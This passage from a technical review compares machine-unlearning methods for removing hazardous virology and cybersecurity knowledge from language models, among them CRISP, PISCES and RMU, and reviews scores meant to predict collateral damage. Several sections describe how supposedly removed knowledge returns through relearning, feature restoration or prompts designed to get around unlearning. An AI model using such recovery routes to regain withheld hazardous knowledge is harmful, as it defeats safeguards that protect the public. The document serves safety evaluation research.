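$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}} = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \text{target}}\;\mathbb{E}_{i \in F}\left[a_i^{(t)} + \lambda c_t\right]$$

Here $F$ is the set of chosen features, $a_i^{(t)}$ is the value of feature $i$ on token $t$, and $c_t$ is the average value of all the dictionary's features on that token. As written, the $\lambda$ term also pushes down every other feature on target text, though much more weakly. With 30 chosen features, $\lambda = 30$ and a dictionary of 16,000 features, the formula pushes down a chosen feature about 19 times as strongly as any other.

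The retention loss, like RMU's, holds the activations on retain text near their original values. A coherence loss does the same at the final layer for 20 short explanations of subjects such as immunity and vaccines, so that the model can still write sensibly about the field. The total is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{coherence}}$$

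with $\alpha = 0.01$, $\beta = 0.99$ and $\gamma = 0.01$.

The best settings for Llama 3.1 8B suppress up to 10 features in every second layer from 4 to 28, but training changes weights only in layers 3 to 9. Features in layer 24 therefore activate less because the input from earlier layers has changed, and anything the layers after 9 store about viruses stays in their weights. Training does reach the layers where the model seems to do much of its fact lookup, since Guo and colleagues found that the closely related Llama 3 8B looks up athletes' sports in layers 2 to 8.

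### How much biology the models kept

Ashuach and colleagues compared CRISP with RMU and with ELM, a fine-tuning method that trains the model to respond to the target subject as if it were a harmless one. They tried 200 settings for each method, chose the best using half of the questions, and tested it on the other half. They measured retained biology knowledge with the high school and college biology sections of MMLU. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the fluency of continuations of 100 biology prompts on a scale from 0 to 2.

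| Model | Method | WMDP biology | Retained biology | All MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 68.29% | 76.81% | 61.15% | 1.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ELM | 41.44% | 62.17% | 55.31% | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RMU | 34.54% | 67.75% | 59.50% | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CRISP | 30.93% | 74.13% | 60.28% | 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 55.26% | 55.27% | 46.30% | 1.07 |
| Gemma 2 2B | ELM | 27.80% | 40.54% | 35.80% | 0.14 |
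| Gemma 2 2B | RMU | 27.79% | 48.77% | 42.77% | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2 2B | CRISP | 29.67% | 54.45% | 46.33% | 0.92 |

Guessing gives 25% accuracy, so the percentages here are shares of the accuracy above that level. On Llama, CRISP removed 86% of it for hazardous biology and 5% for ordinary biology, while RMU removed 78% and 17%. On Gemma, CRISP removed 85% and 3%, and RMU removed 91% and 21%. The ordinary biology scores come from the test half of two MMLU sections, which has only about 230 questions, so CRISP's loss on Llama is about six questions and RMU's is about 21. The exact size of CRISP's loss is therefore uncertain, but its advantage over RMU appears in both models and across most of the settings tested.

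CRISP's advantage is smaller in cybersecurity. On Llama, it lowered the WMDP score from 40.95% to 29.38% and the computer science score from 54% to 53%, while RMU's scores were 33.70% and 55%. Ashuach and colleagues describe the trade-offs of all three methods on Llama as similar.

These are the best published figures so far for keeping biology while removing WMDP knowledge, but they measure how well CRISP separates virology from the rest of biology. A model that lost all its knowledge of viruses could still do well on cells, genetics and ecology. On Zephyr-7B, RMU damaged virology more than any other MMLU subject. Because virology is only one of 57 subjects, even a 26-point loss there would lower the overall average by less than half a point, so the "All MMLU" column can't be used to rule out such a loss.

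Text generated by the models suggests that CRISP may have preserved some ordinary virology knowledge. Given the start of a sentence about viral replication and host cells, the RMU version of Llama repeated meaningless words, while the CRISP version continued correctly with viral proteins. However, CRISP reduced Llama's fluency by more than a third, and one good continuation is weaker evidence than a test of virology knowledge.

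### Virus, flower and crisis features

Ashuach and colleagues sorted the features in late layers into three groups: target features, which are mostly active on virology, benign features, which are mostly active on general biology, and shared features, which are common in both. CRISP suppresses only the target features. The table gives examples, with labels from Neuronpedia:

| Group | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 24 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 14 |
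|---|---|---|
| Target | Viral infections in mammals; spread of infectious disease; immune response | Viral infections and testing; vaccines; the COVID-19 pandemic |
| Benign | Brain and cognitive science; clinical research; synthesis of materials | Orthopaedic conditions; scientific references; health statistics |
| Shared | Programming terms; numerical data; music | Document structure; mathematics; cancer treatment |

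The researchers describe the target features as capturing harmful biosecurity concepts, but the labels seem closer to general topics in infectious disease. None of the top ten labels in either model mentions weapons. Some refer to vaccination and immune response, which are among the subjects a biology model most needs to keep.

Five of Gemma's ten target features have labels unrelated to disease. One is labelled as being about flowers and their seasonal behaviour, but it also activates on texts about viral genome replication and the protein shells of viruses. Another is labelled as being about financial crises, and it also activates on texts about poisonings, terrorist attacks and missile alerts.

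Ashuach and colleagues offer two explanations: the features may combine several concepts, or the automatic labels may be too narrow. The second seems likely for the financial feature, because the word it promotes most is "crisis". It may represent crises in general, including epidemics and market crashes, in which case suppressing it would affect an idea that virology shares with economics. The flower feature is harder to explain, since the tokens it promotes most are fragments of computer code.

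CRISP partly protects against such side effects because it trains the model to suppress a feature on target text while keeping activations steady on retain text. A plant biology paper in the retain corpus would help protect the flower feature's role in botany. The crisis feature has no comparable protection in banking articles, unless the model generalises from the biology texts it was trained on.

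### PISCES, which edits weight vectors without training

*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) also uses SAE features to change a model permanently, but its method, PISCES, involves no fine-tuning. An MLP layer's output is a weighted sum of learned vectors $\mathbf{v}_i$, so an SAE that can break down the output into features can also break down each vector. A neuron whose vector contains a large amount of a "Harry Potter" feature adds that concept to the residual stream whenever it is active.

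PISCES first looks for features that promote or suppress words connected with the concept, and a person checks the list. Let $m_f^i$ be the value of feature $f$ in vector $\mathbf{v}_i$, and $\hat{m}_f$ its highest value in any vector of the layer. The method edits the vectors for which

$$m_f^i \ge \tau\,\hat{m}_f$$

and sets the feature's value in each of them to $-\mu\,\hat{m}_f$, where $\tau$ controls how many vectors change and $\mu$ how strongly. It then rebuilds the vectors and puts them back into the model. If $\hat{m}_f$ is 2, $\tau$ is 0.3 and $\mu$ is 1, every vector with a value of at least 0.6 gets a value of −2. The researchers leave the other vectors alone because each reconstruction introduces a small error.

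The researchers tested PISCES on 11 concepts, including Harry Potter, baseball, guns and uranium. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of the original model's. For Harry Potter, "similar subjects" included *The Lord of the Rings*. In the relearning test, they fine-tuned the edited model on text about the concept, excluding any passage that answered a test question.

| Model | Method | Target concept | Similar subjects | MMLU | Target concept after relearning |
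|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

On Llama, the two methods performed almost equally except on the relearning test, where PISCES did far better. Still, relearning from text that didn't contain the answers brought accuracy back to more than half of its original level in both models, so much of the knowledge must have survived the edit. An edit can also resist relearning without being precise. On Gemma, the fact-editing method MEMIT held relearning to 52.1% but kept only 38% of the accuracy on similar subjects.

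Concepts with clear features of their own in the dictionary, such as golf and baseball, were easier to erase. Across the 11 concepts, the better the features matched a concept, the less accuracy tended to remain (correlation −0.72). Uranium, one of the concepts closest to weapons, had poor features and gave poor results, but one case is weak evidence about hazardous topics in general.

A PISCES edit applies wherever the edited neurons are active. If the same vectors write the viral-replication direction for a restricted report and for a textbook, the edit removes it from both. CRISP can in principle learn to suppress a feature in hazardous virology text and leave it alone in textbooks. But the feature must then stay available for the textbooks, so the knowledge behind it is more likely to remain in the weights.

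### Reading French without writing it

*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) applied the same kind of relearning test to CRISP. It tested Gemma 2 2B on 18 concepts after treatment with either CRISP or RMU. With both methods, accuracy recovered within two training passes over related text and then levelled off. The paper takes such recovery as evidence that a method suppressed knowledge rather than removing it. Ashuach and colleagues themselves warn that information may persist in a treated model.

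*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, a 2026 study of Gemma 3, reports that ablating a single French-specific feature stopped the model from producing French. The model still understood French, and its general reasoning, measured by MMLU, was intact. The study concludes that such interventions change what a model tends to output without changing its knowledge.

Earlier, *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) had described a similar ablation as the loss of a capability. Ablating French features in Gemma 2 2B made the model much worse at predicting French text and hardly affected other languages. The two results are compatible, because a model that understands French but no longer tends to write it would give French words a low probability. This would raise its prediction error on French text, just as losing the capability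 would.

The comparison with virology is imperfect. Every answer has to be in some language, so one feature plausibly controls which language the model uses. There may be no similar feature that controls writing about virology separately from knowledge of it. CRISP also lowered scores on multiple-choice questions, which only require recognising the right option, so its effect goes beyond the tendency to write about a subject. A closer parallel to the French experiment would be to give a CRISP model a passage that draws on the suppressed virology without stating it, and check whether the model can still follow the argument.

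Part of the difficulty is that an SAE never fully reconstructs a model's activations, and changing its features cannot alter the remainder, as *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) points out. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) found that suppressed behaviour could often return even while the targeted features stayed suppressed. In a test on refusals, the information that brought the behaviour back was mainly in that remainder.

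The form of CRISP's loss could also leave a weak signal below a feature's threshold. The feature's value can't fall below zero, so once it reaches zero, the main term of the loss does nothing more to remove that signal. Training left a usable signal in much the same place in the toy networks that suppressed one feature.

### Restoring features in image classifiers

In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) developed a way to test for this without retraining. They worked with image classifiers rather than language models, and compared 12 methods for making a classifier forget one class, such as birds. They first found SAE features specific to the class. Ablating them in the original classifier lowered accuracy on that class by more than 80 points and changed accuracy on the others by less than one point.

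They then ran the same picture through the original and the unlearned classifier and moved each class feature in the unlearned one towards its original value:

$$\hat{h}_j = h_j^{\text{unl}} + \alpha\left(h_j^{\text{orig}} - h_j^{\text{unl}}\right)$$

If the later layers then recognised the bird, the researchers concluded that unlearning had suppressed the class without deleting it. For eight of the 12 methods, accuracy on the forgotten class recovered to more than 80% in at least one layer on both datasets. For one of these methods, which trained the model on random labels for the birds, accuracy rose from 0% to 100%.

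Jang and colleagues also tested retraining. They took a network that had learned from a large general collection of images and trained it on everything except the birds. Its accuracy on birds was 0%, but restoring the features raised it to 99.6%, which they attribute to features the network had learned from the general collection. If they are right, a language model that had never seen a restricted document might still have most of the features needed to represent the document's contents, because it had learned them from ordinary virology.

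However, the test adds a lot of information from the original classifier. With $\alpha = 10$, a feature with an original value of 4 and an unlearned value of 1 gets a value of 31. A successful restoration therefore shows that the later layers can still use the signal, but it is weaker evidence that the unlearned classifier would produce that signal itself. A failed restoration is also ambiguous, because a layer that has been reset may be unable to use a feature that earlier layers still compute. The one method that stayed at 0% throughout had reset some of the layers.

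Jang and colleagues caution that other kinds of network may store information differently, and that SAEs can find features even in networks with random weights. Restoration would be a useful test of CRISP if it included a control, such as trying to restore a class or subject that the model had never learned.

### Making a known name look unknown

Most unlearning methods specify what a model should stop doing, but not what its activations should look like afterwards. In *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025) used the model's response to unfamiliar names as the target. They compared its activations on the names of well-known people and on invented names, and found SAE features that were much more common for one group than for the other.

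To make a model forget Stephen King, they trained it to lower the "known" features and raise the "unknown" ones at the last token of his name:

$$\mathcal{L}_l = \sum_{j \in \text{known}} \max(z_j + c,\, 0) + \sum_{j \in \text{unknown}} \max(-z_j + c,\, 0)$$

Here $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$ in layer $l$ before the SAE sets negative or small values to zero, and $c$ is 1. The loss keeps pushing a known feature down until $z_j$ is below −1, whereas CRISP's loss stops at the threshold where the SAE zeroes the feature.

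Across 100 real people, CRISP lowered accuracy on questions about the forgotten person from 81.1% to 46.8% on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 80.1% to 57.1% on Gemma 2 9B. Accuracy on other knowledge fell by only 0.4 and 1.5 points. The best version of RMU lowered accuracy on the forgotten person to 56.9% and 73.9%. Training stopped for every method before it did much damage to other knowledge, and none of the methods came close to complete forgetting.

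In a second experiment, the researchers listed the 50 tokens most strongly promoted by the activation at the end of the person's name, then counted how many were related to the person. On Llama, they did this after training the model until it stopped answering correctly or reached the experiment's training limit. Gradient ascent, which trains against the correct text, left the count almost unchanged. The method based on unknown names reduced it substantially, especially in the middle and later layers.

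The treated model therefore gathers fewer facts when it processes the name. Gathering these facts is the first step in Geva and colleagues' account of recall. The facts could still be in the weights and be retrievable with another cue. Llama still answered 56.3% of the questions correctly on prompts designed to get around the unlearning.

The approach is also too coarse for dual-use science. Making a virus look unknown would hide its symptoms, history and vaccine along with the restricted facts. The approach might suit an agent with no civilian use, if so little legitimate knowledge about it existed that losing all of it would be acceptable.

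### A feature's value and the energy along its direction

Methods that choose features by one quantity and suppress another can fail in a way that is easy to miss. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) notes that a feature's raw value doesn't measure how much it contributes to the reconstruction, because the contribution also depends on the length of the feature's decoder direction. Seo and Kim (2026), in *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a more serious mismatch that remains even when every direction has length 1.

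They chose features whose squared values were higher on forget text than on retain text. Training then penalised the squared length of the activations along those features' directions, which they call projection energy. Suppose that a feature has direction $\mathbf{u}$, and that its value is the ReLU of the activation's component along $\mathbf{u}$. A forget text has a component of $a$ and a retain text has a component of $-b$, where $b$ is larger than $a$. The ReLU turns $-b$ into zero, so the two gaps have opposite signs:

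$$\text{gap in squared value} = a^2 - 0 > 0, \qquad \text{gap in projection energy} = a^2 - b^2 < 0$$

With $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, the gaps are 4 and −5. The feature looks specific to the forget text, but the penalty falls more heavily on the retain text.

Seo and Kim found the same mismatch in LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in masked tokens over several rounds. The forget texts were about cybersecurity, and the retain texts came from Wikipedia.

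| Stage of writing | Forget minus retain: squared feature values | Forget minus retain: projection energy |
|---|---|---|
| Early | +457 | −905 |
| Middle | +364 | −332 |
| Late | +342 | +946 |

At the early and middle stages, the directions of features selected for the forget text had more energy on the retain text. The measurement covers only 16 texts of each kind. The two columns use different scales, so only their signs can be compared.

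CRISP avoids this mismatch because it both selects and suppresses features by their values. A retain text on which the feature is off adds nothing to the unlearning loss. However, the mismatch affects any method that projects a selected feature's direction out of every activation, because projection removes both positive and negative components.

Seo and Kim also tested how much the choice of features mattered by training against random directions under otherwise identical conditions. At one fairly strong setting, the selected features lowered the cybersecurity score from 43.03% to 26.82%, while random directions lowered it to 32.36%. The selected features also reduced general knowledge more, lowering MMLU from 64.61% to 60.34%, compared with 62.19% for random directions. At these lower scores, both versions gave empty responses to at least 90 of 100 cybersecurity prompts. Across all settings,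 the selected features gave no consistently better trade-off than random directions.

These results come from an unusual kind of model and a different training loss, so they don't show that CRISP's features are unnecessary. But CRISP differs from RMU and ELM in more than its choice of features, so comparing them can't show how much of the benefit comes from that choice. Training CRISP to suppress random features from the same dictionaries, with the same retention and coherence losses, would isolate the effect of feature choice. If the random version kept nearly as much biology knowledge at the same WMDP score, most of the benefit would come from the retention loss and the biology texts it uses.

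## Scores that measure overlap before removal

In the experiments so far, researchers edited a model and then measured how much benign knowledge it had lost. A score computed before the edit would let an engineer decide whether a topic is separate enough to be worth removing. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, proposed one called the Entanglement Score. (This is a different team from the one that studied harmfulness directions.)

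### Scatter divided by separation

The score compares two clouds of activation vectors, one from the retain set $R$ and one from the forget set $S$:

$$\text{ES} = \frac{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}\lVert\phi_i-\mu_R\rVert^2+\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}\lVert\phi_j-\mu_S\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{2}\left(\lVert\mu_R-\mu\rVert^2+\lVert\mu_S-\mu\rVert^2\right)}$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the activation vector of example $i$, taken just before the network's final layer. $\mu_R$ and $\mu_S$ are the averages of the two sets, and $\mu$ is the average of all the examples. The numerator measures the scatter within the sets, and the denominator measures how far their averages are from the overall average, so a higher score means more overlap.

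Suppose each activation is a single number, the retain set is {0, 2} and the forget set is {4, 6}. The set averages are 1 and 5, and the overall average is 3. The scatter is 1 + 1 = 2 and the separation is ½(4 + 4) = 4, so the score is 2/4 = 0.5. If the forget set is {1, 3} instead, the scatter is still 2, but the separation falls to ½(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25 and the score rises to 2/0.25 = 8.

Scores for real networks are much larger, partly because scatter adds up over all the dimensions. Suppose we add to the first example 100 dimensions in which both sets have an average of zero and a variance of 1. The scatter becomes 202 and the score rises from 0.5 to 50.5, but the original dimension still separates the two sets perfectly. A score can therefore be high even when a single direction separates hazardous from benign text, and a linear probe would easily find that direction.

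### Low, medium and high overlap in image classifiers

Zhao and colleagues tested the score on image classifiers rather than language models. They used two ResNet networks on the small-photo collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and two networks on Tiny-ImageNet. For each, they sorted the training images by distance from the overall average. The 3,000 farthest images became the low-overlap forget set, and images closer to the average made up the medium and high sets. The low, medium and high sets had average scores of 310, 1,077 and 1,612 on CIFAR-10, and 964, 2,831 and 3,877 on CIFAR-100.

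The formula gives a score of roughly 13,000 for 3,000 images drawn at random from the 45,000 in the CIFAR-10 training set. All three forget sets, even the "high" one, are therefore easier to distinguish from the remaining images than a random selection would be.

To measure success, Zhao and colleagues compared each unlearned model with one retrained from scratch without the forget set:

$$\text{ToW} = (1-\Delta_{\text{forget}})(1-\Delta_{\text{retain}})(1-\Delta_{\text{test}})$$

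ToW stands for "tug-of-war", and each $\Delta$ is the gap in accuracy between the two models on one set of images. A perfect ToW score is 1. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10, with accuracy on the retained images in the last two columns.

| Method | What it does | ToW, low | ToW, medium | ToW, high | Retain accuracy, low | Retain accuracy, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leaves the model alone | 0.944 | 0.928 | 0.759 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
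| Fine-tune | Trains on the retain set | 0.952 | 0.923 | 0.908 | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| L1-sparse | Does the same with a penalty on weights | 0.945 | 0.926 | 0.836 | 100.0% | 95.2% |
| NegGrad | Raises the loss on the forget set | 0.929 | 0.887 | 0.766 | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| NegGrad+ | Also lowers the loss on the retain set | 0.941 | 0.920 | 0.800 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| SCRUB | Matches the old model on retain images and departs from it on forget images | 0.944 | 0.939 | 0.920 | 100.0% | 99.9% |
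| Influence unlearning | Estimates and undoes the forget set's effect on the weights | 0.928 | 0.890 | 0.744 | 100.0% | 98.2% |
| SalUn | Trains selected weights on wrong labels for forget images | 0.783 | 0.656 | 0.618 | 91.4% | 100.0% |
| Random-label | Trains on random labels for forget images | 0.767 | 0.663 | 0.443 | 95.4% | 91.9% |

On all three image collections, every method had a lower ToW on the high-overlap set than on the low-overlap set. On CIFAR-10, ToW fell least for SCRUB and most for Random-label. Zhao and colleagues conclude that more overlap makes unlearning harder.

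But the untouched model's ToW also fell, from 0.944 to 0.759, and unlearning can't have damaged that model. The fall comes from the images themselves. A model retrained without them classified 95.1% of the low-overlap images correctly but only 77.3% of the high-overlap ones. The original model had memorised more of the high-overlap images, so there was more to unlearn. On that set, fine-tuning improved ToW by 0.149 over the untouched model, compared with 0.008 on the low-overlap set.

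Retain accuracy measures collateral damage more directly, but the results are less consistent. Five methods lost more retain accuracy on the high-overlap set than on the low-overlap set, SalUn lost less, and two methods lost almost none on either. SalUn's low ToW on the high-overlap set came mostly from forgetting too much, since its accuracy on the forget images was 40.7%, compared with 77.3% for the retrained model.

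Zhao and colleagues suggest that wrong labels for forget images spread to retained images with similar activations. SalUn's results on CIFAR-100 fit this explanation, since retain accuracy fell from 100.0% with the low-overlap set to 91.4% with the medium-overlap set, but its results on CIFAR-10 don't. The experiment shows that sets with higher scores were harder to unlearn, but it doesn't isolate overlap as the reason.

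### Two other ways to compare clouds

The Entanglement Score can mislead because it depends on averages. If the retain set is {4, 6} and the forget set is {0, 10}, both averages are 5, so the separation is zero and the score is infinite, even though no forget example is close to a retain example.

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, avoids this by comparing examples in pairs. It needs a similarity function, called a kernel, which is usually 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. MMD then compares similarity within the sets with similarity between them:

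$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(R,R)} + \overline{k(S,S)} - 2\,\overline{k(R,S)}$$

where $\overline{k(R,S)}$ is the average similarity over all pairs with one example from each set. If the clouds coincide, the terms cancel and the result is zero. If they are far apart, the last term disappears and the result is large.

Wasserstein distance measures how far the points of one cloud must move to turn it into the other. This is easy to compute for single numbers. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) explains how to do it for two sets of loss values by sorting both sets, pairing the values in order, and comparing each pair. Points in thousands of dimensions have no such ordering, so the sliced version projects both clouds onto many random directions, sorts and compares the projections along each one, and averages the results.

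The table shows all three measures for the small examples. The MMD column uses the kernel $e^{-(x-y)^2/2}$, and the Wasserstein column gives the average squared distance between paired numbers.

| Retain set | Forget set | Entanglement Score | MMD² | Squared Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 2} | {4, 6} | 0.5 | 1.07 | 16 |
| {0, 2} | {1, 3} | 8 | 0.22 | 1 |
| {4, 6} | {0, 10} | infinite | 1.07 | 16 |

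For MMD and Wasserstein distance, a high value means less overlap. Both correctly treat the last pair of sets as well separated.

A weakness of MMD is that its result depends on how quickly the kernel falls with distance. Zhao and colleagues used MMD to check their partitions. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 0.0515 for the low-overlap set to 0.0284 for the high-overlap set, as expected. On CIFAR-100, it fell by less than 0.1% while the Entanglement Score quadrupled. A kernel that falls too quickly could explain this, because nearly every pair of points would then have a similarity close to zero, wherever the points were.

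Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, used all three measures on language models they had trained to have different degrees of overlap. They call the Entanglement Score the Variance Entanglement Score, or VES. For each text, they averaged the final-layer activations over the tokens and rescaled the result to length 1. Their MMD sums five kernels of different widths, and their Wasserstein distance uses 512 random directions. The values aren't comparable across pairs of subjects, so the paper reports only how each value changed from one model to the next.

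Rescaling has a side effect on the VES. If every vector has length 1, the scatter within a set is

$$\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}\lVert\phi_i-\mu_R\rVert^2 = 1-\lVert\mu_R\rVert^2$$

VES then depends only on the two average vectors and the sizes of the sets. Two pairs of text collections with the same averages and sizes would get the same VES even if one pair had a small group of hazardous texts in the middle of ordinary virology and the other didn't. MMD and sliced Wasserstein distance are therefore worth reporting alongside it.

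### A score from a graph of linked facts

Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, measured something different: how strongly a fact is connected to other facts that a model is supposed to forget. They built one graph from the seven Harry Potter books and another from Wikipedia articles on US senators who served between 2000 and 2010. Each node is a person, place, object or event, and an edge connects two that appear together in the text. A prompt's score is

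$$\text{DWIS} = \sum_{n} \text{freq}(n) \times 0.85^{\,\text{hops}(n)}$$

where $\text{freq}(n)$ is how often the prompt mentions node $n$, and $\text{hops}(n)$ is the number of edges between that node and the nearest of a few central ones, such as the main characters. A prompt that mentions a central character once and a character two steps away twice scores 1 + 2 × 0.7225, or about 2.4.

The researchers compared two unlearning methods on four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters, using 1,200 prompts for each subject. WHP trains a model to continue the forget text in generic ways. GA+KL uses gradient ascent to make the forget text less likely, with a penalty for changing the model's output on other text. The table shows the range of average correlations between a prompt's score and how much the model recalled.

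| Model state | Correlation between score and recall |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | +0.39 to +0.51 |
| After WHP | +0.16 to +0.33 |
| After GA+KL | −0.14 to −0.25 |

The correlation changed sign after GA+KL in all eight combinations of subject and model. Shah and colleagues' explanation is that facts with many connections rely on weights that many other facts to be forgotten also use, so gradient ascent disturbs those weights repeatedly. If so, overlap among the facts to be forgotten would make them easier to remove. The negative correlations are weak, though. A correlation of −0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variance in recall.

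The researchers tested for a causal effect by rewriting prompts to raise or lower their scores. Raising the score increased average recall from 0.11 to 0.69 after WHP and reduced it from 0.13 to 0.04 after GA+KL. Lowering the score had the opposite effects. But the rewrites changed more than the score. In one example, a sentence about Hermione casting a protective spell became one that named the spell, the battle and two of her friends. Even without shared weights, these names could raise recall after WHP by providing extra clues, and could lower it after GA+KL by making the prompt more like the forget text, which could trigger any suppression learned through GA+KL.

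Another result is hard to reconcile with the claim that a higher score lowers recall after GA+KL. Prompts that appealed to authority had the highest average score of the four styles that Shah and colleagues tried, yet their recall was 5 to 17 percentage points higher than that of plain questions in all eight combinations. The negative correlations come from comparisons within each style, so the sign of the relationship depends on which prompts one compares.

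The score also comes from text alone, not from activations or weights, so it reflects how books and articles connect the facts, and the model may have organised them differently. All the facts in the graph belong to the subject being removed, so the score indicates which facts might leak afterwards, not how much the removal harms retained knowledge.

### Predicting damage before an edit

Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, tried to predict how much unlearning harms knowledge outside the forget set, the text a model is meant to unlearn. They sorted Wikipedia passages into 10 subject clusters and drew 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. They ran three unlearning methods on chat models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. With gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity rose to 5.2 times its original value on the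 forget passages, 3.8 times on other passages from the same cluster, and 2.4 times on passages from other clusters. The same model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell in the same order, by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 points.

Their target was the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{\log(\text{perplexity after} / \text{before}) \text{ on other text}}{\log(\text{perplexity after} / \text{before}) \text{ on forget text}}$$

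A value of 0 means the other text was unharmed, and 1 means it was harmed as much as the forget text. The averages above give about 0.81 for passages from the same cluster and 0.54 for the others, so gradient ascent was far from precise.

Su and colleagues trained simple regression models to predict this ratio from 80 features of the two sets of text, such as length and variety of vocabulary. The strongest single feature was the distance between the average embeddings of the two sets, which is close to the denominator of the Entanglement Score. On Llama, a predictor that used only the relation between the average embeddings produced rankings of the damage that correlated with the actual rankings at 0.35 to 0.60, depending on the unlearning method. With the full set of features, the correlations were 0.54 to 0.59. Elsewhere the paper reports correlations as high as 0.93 for what seems to be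 the same kind of test, so it is unclear how good the predictions are.

The embeddings came from a small language model separate from the one due to have knowledge removed, and they measure how similar the texts are in meaning. This works to some degree, which suggests that an engineer could get a rough warning without examining the target model's internals. But because the embeddings come from another model, the result is weak evidence about directions or weights inside the target model.

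Work on individual facts supports the link between closeness and damage. *GONE* (2026) grouped retained facts by their similarity, inside the model, to the facts being forgotten. After unlearning, the probability of the right answer differed by 10% between the most and least similar quarters. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found that a model's answers changed more on retained examples close to the forget set.

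*Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) proves a version of this for linear regression, where a short calculation shows the reason. Suppose that a model predicts $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}$, and that one step of gradient ascent on a forget example $\mathbf{x}_f$ changes the weights by $\eta\,\mathbf{x}_f$, where the number $\eta$ depends on the size of the step and the error. The prediction for another example $\mathbf{x}$ then changes by

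$$\eta\,\mathbf{x}_f\cdot\mathbf{x}$$

If both vectors have length 1, the change is proportional to the cosine between them. An example with a cosine of 0.3 changes 30% as much as the forget example. Projecting out the same direction would remove only 9% of the example's squared length, which is the square of the cosine. Gradient ascent could therefore do more harm than projection at the same modest overlap, at least in a linear model with no training to protect the retained examples.

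These results suggest that it is better to score each retained text than to give the whole retain set one score. A retain set that is mostly history and geography could be far from the forget set on average, yet contain a few virology texts that are very close to it. Those few texts would barely change the overall score, even though the model's performance on them is the most likely to drop after removal.

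### What a score can miss

An overlap score can depend on the layer where it is measured. Zhao and colleagues measured activations just before an image classifier's output, and Wybitul and colleagues used the final layer of a language model. But language models seem to look up many facts in early layers, and RMU scrambles activations at a layer that the engineer chooses. Texts whose activations are close together at that layer could be far apart at the last one. Researchers could measure every layer, but they would still have to establish which layer's score predicts the damage from removal.

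Averaging over tokens can hide a small amount of hazardous detail. If 10 tokens in a text of 1,000 differ from ordinary biology by 5 units along some direction, the average differs by only 0.05. Differences in style affect nearly every token, so averaging shrinks them much less. Two sets of papers could therefore look well separated because their formats differ, or badly entangled because the hazardous part is short.

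Activations at one layer also don't show all the sharing in weights, such as attention heads that help to recall both restricted and harmless facts. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) tests for such conflicts with gradients, which measure how a small change to each weight would affect the loss. If $g_r$ is the gradient of the loss on retained data, a weight change $\Delta w$ does no immediate harm as long as

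$$g_r\cdot\Delta w \le 0$$

The paper derives a condition under which no change can both meet this requirement and make the model forget as much as the engineer demands. An engineer can check the condition before unlearning begins. However, it applies to only one small step at a time, and the gradients change during training.

A third kind of score is based on processing steps. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) scores each example by the circuit the model uses to process it, and reports that the scores reliably separate easy-to-forget examples from hard ones across unlearning methods. Such a score could detect shared retrieval steps that a comparison of activations would miss, but it measures how hard an example is to forget, not which harmless answers would get worse.

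The most serious problem with using the Entanglement Score for hazardous knowledge is that the result depends on which texts are chosen as the retain set. Suppose the WMDP papers have values of 4 and 6 on some scale, Wikitext has 0 and 2, and ordinary virology has 3 and 5. With Wikitext as the retain set, the score is 0.5, and removal looks safe. With virology as the retain set, it is 8. Both scores are correct, but only the second is relevant to someone who wants to keep virology.

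The forget texts can also be a poor proxy for the knowledge that a benchmark tests. *SHRED* (2026) estimates that the WMDP cybersecurity texts teach the answers to only about 10% to 15% of the benchmark's cybersecurity questions. The estimate is rough because it relies on a check of five questions, only one of which was a real match. If it is approximately right, a score computed from those texts captures little of the knowledge that most of the questions test. The score could also mispredict the effects of RMU, which *SHRED* describes as disrupting reasoning about the whole subject, including questions that the texts never covered.

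*PreUnlearn* comes close to testing whether an overlap score can predict the damage from removing hazardous knowledge, but it used Wikipedia passages and did not try RMU. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy far more in virology than in college biology. A useful score, computed on the original model from the WMDP forget texts and texts on each subject, would therefore have to place virology much closer to the hazardous papers than college biology. Two subjects are too few to establish a correlation, but the same calculation would work for all 57 MMLU subjects.

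## Six models trained with different degrees of overlap

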